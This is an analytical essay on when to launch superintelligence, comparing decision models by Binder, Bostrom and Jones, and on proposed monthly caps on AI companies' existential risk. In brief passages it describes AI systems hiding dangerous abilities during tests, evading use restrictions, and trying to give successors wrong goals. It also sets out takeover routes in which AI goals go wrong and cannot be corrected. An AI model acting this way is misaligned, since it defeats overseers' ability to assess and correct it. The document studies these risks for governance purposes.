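Binder's 2021 model gives an exact rule for when to launch a superintelligence by comparing the risk that a year of research removes with the risk that a year of waiting adds.

Until the launch of a superintelligence, humanity faces a background hazard m, the rate of extinction from all other causes. The launch carries a one-time extinction risk P(t), which falls as research advances. If humanity survives the launch, the superintelligence protects it from every other danger. The goal is to make a successful launch as likely as possible.

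The chance of surviving both the wait and a launch at time t is

W(t) = exp(−mt) × (1 − P(t))

Differentiating gives the effect of waiting slightly longer:

W′(t) = exp(−mt) × [−P′(t) − m(1 − P(t))]

Here −P′(t) is the speed at which research lowers the risk. The chance of success rises while the bracket is positive, so it is worth waiting as long as

−P′(t)/(1 − P(t)) > m

The left side is the proportional growth in the chance that a launch would succeed. Cutting the risk from 90% to 89% raises that chance from 10% to 11%, which is a tenth more. Cutting it from 20% to 19% raises the chance from 80% to 81%, which is only an eightieth more. A one-point cut in risk therefore justifies a longer wait when the launch is more dangerous.

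### A worked example

Suppose the transition risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate, r, of 10% a year. The rule is then to launch once the risk has fallen to m/(m + r), where m is the background hazard. The table shows the chance of success for two values of m.

| Years waited | Transition risk at launch | Chance of success if m is 0.1% a year | Chance of success if m is 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
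| 0 | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 91.7% | 72.1% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 95.4% | 59.0% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 96.1% | 46.8% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95.0% | 28.6% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 90.5% | 8.2% |

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the threshold is about 1%, and the risk takes about 30 years to fall that far. Launching ten years too early or twenty years too late adds only about one percentage point to the total risk, while launching immediately adds 16.

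With a background hazard of 2.5% a year, the threshold is 20%. The risk is already at that level, so there is no reason to wait. A hazard of 2.5% is implausibly high as humanity's yearly risk of extinction, but it is roughly the yearly death rate of a person with 40 years left to live, so someone who cares only about their own survival would use it in the formula.

Binder noticed that this could put the interests of individual actors in conflict with humanity's. A government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would accept a transition risk of 9%, nine times the level that is best for humanity in the example. Publishing a safety technique might then do harm if it made a launch safe enough for that government but still too dangerous for everyone else. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would lead the government to launch at once. In the model, however,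 the government would otherwise have launched within three years, once the risk had fallen to 9%, so the technique does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have prevented that later launch.

The rule can mislead if research progress comes in bursts. Suppose the risk will stay at 20% for two years and then fall to 10% after a breakthrough. Following the rule would mean launching during the first two years, because the risk isn't falling then, but waiting for the breakthrough would raise the chance of success from 80% to about 90%.

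A constant background hazard also means that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is, because it is otherwise certain to die out. With a 20% transition risk and a 0.1% yearly background hazard, no amount of research could justify waiting more than 223 years. After that, the chance of having survived the wait is below 80%, which is the chance of surviving an immediate launch.

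### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence from the point of view of people alive today. This person-affecting view gives no weight to people who might exist in the future. It supports the comparison with surgery because everyone now alive will eventually die, most of them from disease or ageing, unless medicine improves enormously. About 170,000 people die every day.

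The simplest version offers two options, an immediate launch or none at all. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 more years to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

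This holds for any x below 97%. The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40, and because a 3% chance of 1,400 years counts as better than a certain 40 in this calculation. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, giving 60 instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

The 97% figure also depends on everyone getting the longer life. A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper suggested that the treatments might go only to billionaires. If 3,000 people out of 8 billion gained 1,360 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 1 in 80,000.

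A second model allows the launch to wait for safety research. It works like Binder's, with the death rate of an individual in place of humanity's extinction rate. If m₀ is the death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[P(0) × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Setting m₁ to zero gives Binder's result exactly. The table shows the best wait for several starting risks and rates of progress.

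| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31 in the second row. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

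The 20% risk falling by 10% a year is the same as in the earlier example. The best wait is eight months instead of zero because Bostrom compounds the 10% once a year, which makes the risk fall slightly faster, and accounts for deaths after a successful launch. The same compounding shortens the wait for humanity as a whole from 30 years to 29.

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and research is fairly slow. Fast research makes the risk low enough to accept within a year or two, while very slow research doesn't save enough people to make up for those who die waiting. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, launching is worthwhile once the risk falls to 18.6%, which takes about 15 years from a starting risk of 95%.

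People with different death rates would choose different launch dates. On the same assumptions, someone with ten years left would launch immediately at any risk up to 48%. Someone with 60 years left would wait four years for a 20% risk to fall to 13%. Bostrom concludes that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would also favor an earlier date.

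### Discounting distant years

Most of the 1,400 years are far off, and many people care less about the distant future than about the next few decades. A discount rate of 3% a year reduces the value of the long life from 1,400 years to about 33, and the value of the ordinary life from 40 years to 18. The long life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, and the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

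Discounting also makes it worth waiting longer, extending the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With fast research, discounting hardly changes the dates, because its effect over a year or two is small.

The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, because impatient people then want to reach it soon. If each year after the launch is worth two years of life before it, the 2.6-year wait drops back to zero.

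Bostrom also considers people who value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Using a curve from health economics, he finds that people who value extra years in this way would wait 1.1 years in the same case. The curve is gentle, and without discounting it would lower the 97% threshold only to about 93%.

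### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research may become much more productive once researchers can study the system they are trying to make safe. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. In one set of scenarios, research lowers the risk by 5% a year before AGI exists. During the pause, it lowers the risk at an annual rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that.

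On these numbers, the first 1.3 years of the pause remove 48% of the remaining risk. Before AGI exists, the same reduction would take almost 13 years. If AGI is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50% risk, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once it arrives. If people could also speed up AGI, they would do best to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would then launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

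The advice assumes the burst of progress. It also assumes that AGI is harmless until people release it, which is doubtful after the Hugging Face attack. Bostrom accepts that the world may become more dangerous around the time AGI arrives, and treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. If the death rate doubled during the pause, several of the best pause lengths would shrink from over a year to a few months.

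Researchers may also learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. In another version, nobody knows whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and researchers run a test each time they reduce the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. The best policy is then to launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures. If AGI is five years away and research removes 10% of the risk a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly, because good results make it reasonable to launch sooner.

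Bostrom does not conclude that governments should impose such a pause. A badly timed one might discredit later pauses, an exemption for national security might move the work into military programmes, and an international ban might become permanent. He prefers that a company ahead of its competitors use its lead for extra safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. One commenter replied that most of the dangers Bostrom lists are ways a pause could fail, so they are no argument against one that works.

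### A danger that lasts as long as AI runs

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, instead asks how long society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year and humanity faces a constant extinction hazard of, say, 1% a year. When people switch the AI off, the danger ends and they keep what they have gained. Because the yearly risk never falls, waiting before starting the AI achieves nothing, and the choice is when to stop it.

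Jones measures the cost of dying in units of consumption. American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. One more year of AI at a 1% risk costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's. The 10% gain from that year is larger, so it is worth continuing. At a 2% risk, the cost is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so people should turn the AI off immediately.

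As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and a year of life is worth more in comparison. If the yearly risk is 1%, they should stop taking it when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Best running time | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
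|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27-fold | 2% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, without limit. The value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before it is time to stop. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, a typical American already has six sevenths of the maximum. Infinite wealth would add only the last seventh, so it could not justify a one-time extinction risk above about 14%. With a γ of 3, the limit is about 8%.

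These limits are far below Bostrom's 97% because they count gains in wealth, while Bostrom counts extra years of life. More wealth improves a year of life only up to the ceiling, but in Bostrom's basic model the thousandth year is worth as much as the first. Jones found the same difference, and warns that even cautious people would accept large existential risks if AI greatly reduced ordinary deaths. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will mainly make people richer or keep them alive.

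Houlden's later extension, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), adds the option of pausing to make AI safer. The original results contained a coding error, and the corrected results from August 2025 show that some pauses are worthwhile after all.

Growiec and Prettner describe Jones's model as having a one-off risk, while Bostrom describes it as having a constant annual risk. Both descriptions fit because the risk builds up at a yearly rate, but in the simple version of the model all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors are safe forever.

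Growiec and Prettner allow the danger to continue. They consider an AI that automates all human work and takes over the main decisions in society. One route to disaster is that its goals are wrong from the start. Another is that its goals are good at first but become harmful later, perhaps because of a slowly building side effect of growth, and nobody can correct them. Their formula for the total risk is

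p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong, and p₄ that nobody can correct them if they start out right. If each is 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%. Someone who counted only the moment of takeover would miss a third of the risk.

In this model, humanity faces a hazard rate that can change at any time after the takeover, and the value of each future year is multiplied by the chance that anyone is still alive. If wellbeing has a ceiling, a planner acting for humanity would give up a lot to remove even a small extinction risk, and might abandon the technology if some risk always remained. This result can reverse only if wellbeing has no ceiling, because the gains from success can then outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would give up a lot for safety.

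### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving support to a reckless race. Häggström mainly objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. Bostrom's paper states this restriction openly, but Häggström calls the statement a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while policymakers act on them.

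Several forum commenters objected on similar grounds. One thought the view was close to that of someone willing to kill others to avoid their own death. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on a very small chance of immortality. The paper's simplest numbers do imply this, since under them any generation with a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years should have taken the bet.

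Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it was useful to study the parts separately. He had also intended to analyse the best date for reducing existential risk, but left that out to keep the paper to a manageable length. He also thought that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live.

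The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist, which seems right. A government that gave the whole human future only a small fraction of the weight it gives its citizens would still have a reason to wait that the paper's models leave out.

Another objection is that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want their children to grow up, or humanity to continue. Häggström expects that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait longer, while concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end would require a separate analysis.

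Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison makes the omission more obvious, because a patient chooses to risk their own life, while a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's. When a forum commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that a patient still benefits from an analysis of the risks before choosing, and that his models don't settle who should decide.

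A commenter pointed to a footnote saying the probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simplest model, it would then be better to kill 97% of people to give the other 3% 1,400-year lives, which almost everyone would find horrifying. The commenter thought a 97% chance of killing everyone was even worse, because there might be no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure concerns only whether life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop.

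Other commenters wanted the paper to give more attention to ways of extending life without superintelligence, such as better medicine or preserving people's brains until doctors can revive them. Bostrom agrees that a major advance against ageing would justify a much longer wait. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. But he treats this as a separate scenario and doesn't estimate how likely it is, so his main tables may overstate how much people would lose by waiting.

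In the basic model, if the best wait is three years today, it will be two years next year, because a year of research brings the risk a year closer to the threshold. This answers a commenter's worry that people would postpone the launch for ever because those alive next year would also find it best to wait three years. Endless delay could still happen if each new group of decision-makers expected to live long enough to leave the risk to the next group.

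### Whose survival, and for how long?

The one-time framing and the choice of whose deaths to count have separate effects on the answer. The table shows the wait that gives the longest expected survival, for humanity or for a person alive today, when the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The second and fourth rows add a continuing hazard of 1% a year from AI after a successful launch.

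| Whose survival counts | Hazard before launch | Hazard after a successful launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's | 0.1% a year | None | 29 years |
| Humanity's | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | Never launch |
| People now alive | 2.5% a year | 0.07% a year | 8 months |
| People now alive | 2.5% a year | 1.07% a year | 5.7 years |

The first and third rows both treat the launch as a one-time risk that ends nearly all other danger, but the third counts only existing people. The wait in the first row is more than 40 times as long, and the risk at launch is about 1%, compared with 19% in the third. The case for hurrying therefore comes mostly from counting deaths from ordinary causes, which kill individuals without ending humanity.

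The assumption that the danger ends has a large effect by itself. If a hazard of 1% a year continued after a successful launch, people now alive could expect to live about 93 more years instead of 1,400. The highest risk they should accept in an all-or-nothing choice would fall from 97% to 57%, and the best wait would rise from eight months to nearly six years. For humanity as a whole, the launch would replace a hazard of 0.1% a year with one of 1%, so no amount of research on the transition alone would make launching worthwhile.

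Many people would fall between the two views of whose survival matters. One forum commenter supposed that people alive today would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. They would then wait 11 years in the case where purely selfish people would wait eight months. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

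## Can a regulator cap the risk per month?

A government could limit the existential risk that each AI company creates in a month, much as it limits the pollution from a factory. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes such a cap, with 1% per company per month as an example. The group, which calls its ideas tentative, wrote the proposal within about a week of an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of slowing automated AI development.

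The cap is the most ambitious of four options. The government could instead:

- halt all improvement of the leading models for a time;
- make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research;
- let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

Inspectors could check these rules fairly easily, but the rules control the pace of development, which is only a rough guide to the danger. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run cap on the risk itself would be better, although it would take longer to prepare.

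Outside assessors would get the same access to each company as its employees. They would estimate how much risk the company will create over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can wait for the first failure before tightening the rules.

How a regulator averages risk estimates could decide whether a company passes. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the simple average is 3.7%, which exceeds a 1% cap, but the median is exactly at the cap. Disagreements that large seem likely.

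The assessors also need to agree on what they are estimating. An AI takeover would probably involve many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. The deaths of a billion people would be a clear sign of a takeover, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. The AI Futures Project prefers an earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, but admits that such signs are vaguer and may be harder to agree on.

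### Where the 1% comes from

The figure comes from a worked example, the 18-month scenario that Gan also uses, in which the risk is 75% at full speed and about 40% with the cap. The AI Futures Project says that with three leading companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

It does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.511. Dividing by three companies gives 0.170 each, and dividing that by 18 months gives 0.95% a month. (Dividing the 40% itself by three and by 18 gives 0.74%, which also rounds to 1%.)

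However, the period would last 18 months only if companies worked at full speed, and the cap is meant to slow them down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, so a capped period could last about 30 months. The table shows how much the longer period matters.

| Length of the dangerous period | Average monthly hazard per company that gives a 40% total risk | Total risk if three companies each stay at 1% a month |
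|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.42% | 30% |
| 18 months | 0.95% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 59% |
| 60 months | 0.28% | 83% |

So the 1% fits a period of 18 months. Over 30 months, three companies that stayed within the cap could create a total risk of 59%, well above the 40% in the example. The group also expects the early months to be safer than the later ones and would therefore set the monthly maximum above the average, which would allow an even higher total.

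The total risk also depends on the number of companies. If a fourth company joined and also ran a risk of 1% a month, the total over 18 months would rise from 42% to 51%, even though every company obeyed the rule.

The AI Futures Project suggests setting the limit at whatever level the United States could achieve without help from other countries, so the 1% is not a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The government could tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

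### Aviation and nuclear power

A 1% monthly limit is extremely loose by the standards of other dangerous industries, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. It cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The table converts each figure to a yearly risk.

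| Activity | Limit or benchmark | Risk in a year of continuous operation | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an aircraft | 1 in 1 billion per hour | 0.0009% | One aircraft and the people aboard |
| Running a reactor | 1 in 10,000 per year | 0.01% | One reactor core, sometimes with a release of radiation |
| Running an AI company | 1% per month | 11.4% | Human control of the future, for good |

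An aircraft at the limit would have to fly nonstop for more than 1,100 years to build up the risk that the AI company is allowed to take in a month.

A rate suits aviation because aircraft make many similar flights and engineers can learn from the failures. Nobody can test a new aircraft for a billion hours, but engineers can measure how often its parts fail and calculate the risk of a combined failure from that. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

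The nuclear industry has a smaller but still useful record. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five cores. That is about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the benchmark. Regulators could discover this and demand changes because both they and the industry survived the accidents, terrible as some of them were.

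No such record can exist for existential catastrophes. An assessor could learn little about the monthly rate even from a long run without one. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1% a month, they would need about 300 catastrophe-free months of operation, all equally dangerous. Three companies together would take more than eight years to accumulate them. In the worked example, the dangerous period lasts 18 months, and the systems at the end are far more capable than those at the beginning.

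*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons why AI companies can't rely on learning from accidents as older industries did. AI abilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, before anyone has built adequate safeguards. Unlike a faulty valve, an AI system might also hide dangerous abilities during a test, or find a way around the restrictions on its use.

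Assessors would therefore have to rely mainly on arguments about how a system could fail and what would stop it. Other industries call a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company thinks it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

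Outside assessors are starting to get the necessary access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from the inside. Turning their findings into a probability is a separate problem. METR had already published a risk report on several companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that it contained no numerical risk estimates.

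### A ceiling and a deadline

If assessors could measure the hazard, could companies keep it under a cap without falling too far behind a rival? Gan studies this question in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using a model in which the hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model, scaled from 0 at the start of the dangerous period to 1 at the end. The first term, h(F), is the state hazard of running a model with that capability. The second term is the step hazard, which is the danger per unit of capability gained, k(F), multiplied by the speed of progress.

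S is the stock of safety knowledge. Increasing S reduces both hazards by the same proportion, and adding 0.69 halves them. In the main scenario, a month of research at the usual effort (5% of the company's computing power) reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

The regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and to set a deadline that limits how late any level of capability may arrive. The deadline covers every level because a rival could overtake at any point. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies, and the deadline at 12 months.

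At full speed, most of the danger comes in the last three months, so the company stays below the ceiling until month 13 without special effort. But without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.

Safety research has to halve that hazard nearly six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows, but it must also use some of its computing power to develop the models. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could not keep both promises under any plan.

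One plan that can work is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follow its original development timetable exactly 12 months late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development takes only an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

The plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. At the assumed productivity, it is 2%. Customers receive no AI services for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would be 8%.

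These are scenario values, not estimates. Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of real safety research reduces the hazard, so the regulator has to write the rule before knowing this.

The right cap also depends on the estimate of total risk. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, far below 75%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and followed the same pattern over time, every hazard in the scenario would be about a thirteenth as large. A cap of 1% for each of three companies would then have no effect until the last month. To have the same effect as Gan's cap, it would have to be about 0.12% per company.

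### When safety research disappoints

A cap fixes the monthly hazard and lets the delay vary. If shares of computing power are fixed instead, the models arrive on known dates, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. If that research were half as productive as assumed, the cap would delay development by 25 months instead of 12. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the delay would be 52 months, and a rival would probably have taken the lead by then.

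The delay can itself increase the total risk. Gan finds that if research is half as productive, the ceiling raises that risk by 6.6 percentage points compared with having no ceiling. The company slows down only when the ceiling forces it to, and by then its AI models are already dangerous to run. It then spends many extra months with them while research adds little protection. Across ten versions of Gan's model, the effect of the ceiling ranges from a 24-point increase in risk to a 74-point reduction.

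If the risk from running a company's present model already exceeds the cap, the company would still be in breach even if it stopped all development. It could comply by withdrawing the model, and the AI Futures Project counts this as one of the main advantages of a cap. A company that catches a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals needs to stop using that model, which a rule about the pace of development would not require.

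### What a monthly cap rewards

A cap gives companies a reason to choose safer methods even when these take more resources. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a design that is ten times less efficient but easier to control. A company that adopted it in a race would fall behind, but under a cap the safer design would help the company continue development while staying within the limit. Companies would also have reasons to restrict what their internal AI systems can do and to decide in advance who may shut a system down.

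A cap also slows companies most when the danger is greatest. Fixed limits on computing power, by contrast, add most of their extra time while AI systems are less capable. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when more capable systems could help with safety research.

But a cap rewards only work that lowers the risk in the period the assessors examine. At the start of Gan's scenario, a month of ordinary safety research lowers the cumulative hazard still to come by about 0.115, but it lowers the current monthly hazard by only about 0.0004, roughly 300 times less. A company already below the cap gets no credit for this research. It might still do the research if it expected to have trouble meeting the cap later, but the AI Futures Project concedes that its proposal may not encourage long-term work enough.

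A monthly cap can also forbid a smaller total risk while allowing a larger one. Under a cap of 1% a month, a company could not launch a system with a one-time risk of 5%, even if there were no risk afterward. But it could run systems with a risk of 1% a month for five years, a cumulative risk of about 45%.

Companies could also meet the cap by spreading the same risk over more months. Suppose that developing a stronger model carries a cumulative hazard of 0.06 at any speed. Developing it in three months would break the cap, with a hazard of 2% a month, but taking six months would lower the hazard to 1% a month and meet the cap. The risk from developing the model is 5.8% either way, and the slower schedule adds three months of danger from the models already running. The delay helps only if the company uses it to make the new model safer, or if rushing was part of the danger.

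Even a month can be too long to average over. In the last month of Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard climbs from about 0.37 to 1.20 a month, and the chance of catastrophe that month is 48%. An assessor who assumed the first day's rate would last all month would estimate 31%. An average over the whole 18 months would not show the peak at all.

A cap can also conflict with the aim of reducing total risk. When research grows more productive but early knowledge goes out of date, a 12-month pause reduces total risk the most if it starts at month 9.2. Under a cap of 0.15 a month, Gan finds that the company has to wait until at least month 13.5, because if it starts earlier, too much of its knowledge goes out of date to keep the final models under the cap. The later pause cuts total risk by 43.2 percentage points instead of 47.9.

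The ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for the full 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The plan to learn first has a much lower risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

Gan mentions an alternative, a budget for cumulative hazard, which would limit the total risk directly. To keep the total risk at 40%, each of three companies could have a budget of 0.17. A company could use it at 1% a month for 17 months, or on a single launch with a risk of about 16%. Companies would have more reason to do safety research early, because it would make the rest of the budget last longer. But a budget would be hard to enforce once a company had used it up, because the company would then have to reduce its risk to zero. If AI remained slightly dangerous for ever,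 any fixed budget would eventually run out.

### Pressure on the assessors

If an assessor estimates the risk at 1.2% and the company estimates it at 0.8%, nobody can prove which is right. Companies would have strong reasons to persuade assessors that their systems are safe. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be harder with limits on computing power, which apply equally to every company and which outsiders can check.

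A cap on each company's own risk also leaves out effects on others. A company that stays longer at a low level of capability gives competitors less to steal or copy, which may make everyone safer, but an assessment of next month's risk would capture little of that benefit. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project warns that a badly run cap could displace simpler rules that are harder to manipulate.

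### Limits in company policies and the law

The published safety policies of AI companies contain little that resembles a monthly cap. Stelling and colleagues compared the policies of twelve companies and found none that combined the severity of a harm with the probability of it that the company would accept. A monthly or yearly limit requires such a probability.

xAI's and OpenAI's policies put numbers on the size of a harm but not on its acceptable probability. xAI defined a catastrophe from misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another of OpenAI's thresholds refers to time, but it measures the speed of progress. It applies if AI makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

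Most companies use capability thresholds instead. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine companies have them. When a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Because this check comes before a particular step, it suits a transition risk better than a state risk. It doesn't limit how much risk may build up while the company runs the model for months or years.

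Safeguards usually have to meet a standard stated in words. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI began rewriting this policy after the Hugging Face attack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

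The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative. Its reviewers urged Anthropic to adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A cap on each company's own risk would stop companies from using competitors in the same country as an excuse not to pause, although the AI Futures Project would relax the cap if China sped up.

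The main laws don't set a maximum probability of catastrophe per month or per year either. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety policies. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose models pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice that also requires a safety policy.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, including loss of control, and keeps the remaining risk within "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure for those levels. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A long series of smaller incidents, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, might never meet that definition.

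California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Publishing a monthly limit would make a company's violations easier to identify, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

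## Do people's estimates change as they should when the time horizon changes?

A longer time horizon can never lower a cumulative probability, because a catastrophe within 50 years is also a catastrophe within 100. How much the probability should rise depends on when the danger occurs. Someone who puts the risk at 5% within 100 years, and expects the same hazard rate forever, should say 40% for 1,000 years and nearly 100% for all time. Someone who expects all the danger to come from one transition this century should say 5% for all three periods. Both sets of answers are consistent, so survey respondents who give the same answer at two horizons aren't necessarily making a mistake.

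### The same answer for a century and for ever

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Its autumn 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random, of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

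| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances, no horizon | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI, no horizon | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median estimate was 5% with or without the 100-year limit, but the mean was 1.8 percentage points lower with it. Answers varied so much that chance could explain this difference. A 95% confidence interval for the true reduction, calculated from the published spreads and group sizes, runs from about −0.3 to 3.9 points. The survey is therefore consistent with the horizon having no effect, and also with respondents placing almost a quarter of the average risk more than a century away.

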